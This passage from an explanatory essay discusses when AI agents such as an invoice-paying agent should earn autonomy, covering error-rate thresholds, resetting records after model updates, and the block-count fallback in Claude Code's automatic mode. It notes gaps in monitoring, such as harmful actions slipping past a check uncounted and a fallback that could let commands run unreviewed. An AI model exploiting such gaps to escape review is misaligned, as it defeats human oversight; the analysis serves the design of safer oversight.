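These tests are hard to pass even for a good agent. An agent that gets exactly 0.1% of payments wrong would need more than two and a half years, on average, to make 3,000 correct payments in a row. An agent with a tenth of that error rate would take about six months. The company might reasonably accept a higher limit for payments it can recover.

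The rule also assumes that somebody notices the errors. An officer who approves everything without reading it would give the agent a perfect record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore separates three measures: how often people approve proposals, how often they change them first, and how often the results are right. If a reviewer approved every database query but only after correcting the dates, the approval rate would be 100%, yet the agent would repeat the mistake if it worked alone. A reviewer can also approve a larger share of proposals unchanged while more of the results need reversing later, which is a reason not to promote the agent.

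*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) measures the share of an agent's outputs that a person had to correct. Promotion decisions use separate blocks of outputs, so that the same good run doesn't count twice. For live monitoring, supervisors can use a rolling window, which shows trouble sooner. The invoice agent's table similarly uses errors in the last 100 payments.

Some errors appear only weeks later, when a supplier asks for its money. The two-month minimum allows time for such complaints to arrive. But even a perfect record with honest invoices is little evidence of how the agent would handle fraudulent ones, so the company should include some false invoices in its tests.

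A system may never handle enough cases of a rare action to justify giving it more freedom. If suppliers change their bank details five times a month, collecting 500 cases would take more than eight years. Good results with routine invoices can't make up for the missing cases, because processing invoices is a different job. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, each class of action has its own record, and some classes always require approval. Changes to bank details belong in one of those classes.

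### Why an update resets the count

The 3,000 payments are evidence only about the agent that made them. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the company has no record of payments made by the new one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that even closely related models can differ greatly in how readily they act alone.

Giving an unchanged model a new task causes the same problem. An agent that matches invoices well may be poor at negotiating late fees. The company's other systems can change too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that organisations move databases, alter data formats and update the tools that agents use. The paper suggests requiring minimum standards of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work, much as aviation systems need certification.

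Under a strict reset, the agent never reaches 3,000 payments if the supplier updates the model every three months, because it makes only about 1,800 between updates. The company could keep using an older version for longer, but it would then miss corrections to known faults.

*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent earns each level for a particular class of task and loses it automatically if its results get worse in repeated tests or real use, for example after a model upgrade. The company could similarly test the new model by running 3,000 old invoices through it, without sending any money, and comparing its choices with the correct ones.

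These tests can't fully replace real payments, since the stored invoices don't include problems that will first appear next month, and the test system isn't the bank's real system. A sensible compromise would be to test the system on the stored invoices and then require approval for the next 500 real payments.

Feng and colleagues propose a different approach in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which an outside body would test an agent and certify that it operates at or below a stated level of autonomy. Minor updates could get a faster review. That would reduce the burden of frequent updates, but somebody must decide which updates are minor, and a small change to a model can have effects that its developer didn't expect.

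### Rules already in use

The automatic mode in Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval if its check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Users can also change the mode at any time.

Three blocks in a row are a good sign that the agent is stuck. Twenty in a session are harder to interpret, because sessions differ in length. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would reach twenty blocks through false alarms alone. The rule also counts only blocked actions, so harmful actions that get past the check would never trigger it.

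The fallback to manual approval is safe in one important respect, because the agent waits if the user is away. But the change can also loosen some controls. Anthropic says the broad permission rules that automatic mode ignores apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If the automatic fallback also restores them, a command that automatic mode would have checked could run without anyone reviewing it. Users would be safer if those rules stayed suspended until they chose to restore them.

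Thareja and colleagues are more cautious in Pegasus AI Studio. They would let agents resubmit a repaired workflow unattended only once there is evidence that the agents can do so reliably without human correction. That evidence would come from records of failures and users' feedback.

General guidance on AI agents in 2026 similarly recommends that agents earn autonomy by showing they are reliable, and that developers use performance records to decide when to relax approval. It also acknowledges that rules and institutions haven't kept up with how developers grant and adjust autonomy.

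By that standard, Anthropic's tests of automatic mode are only a start, because they don't show how the agent will perform on a particular company's live database.
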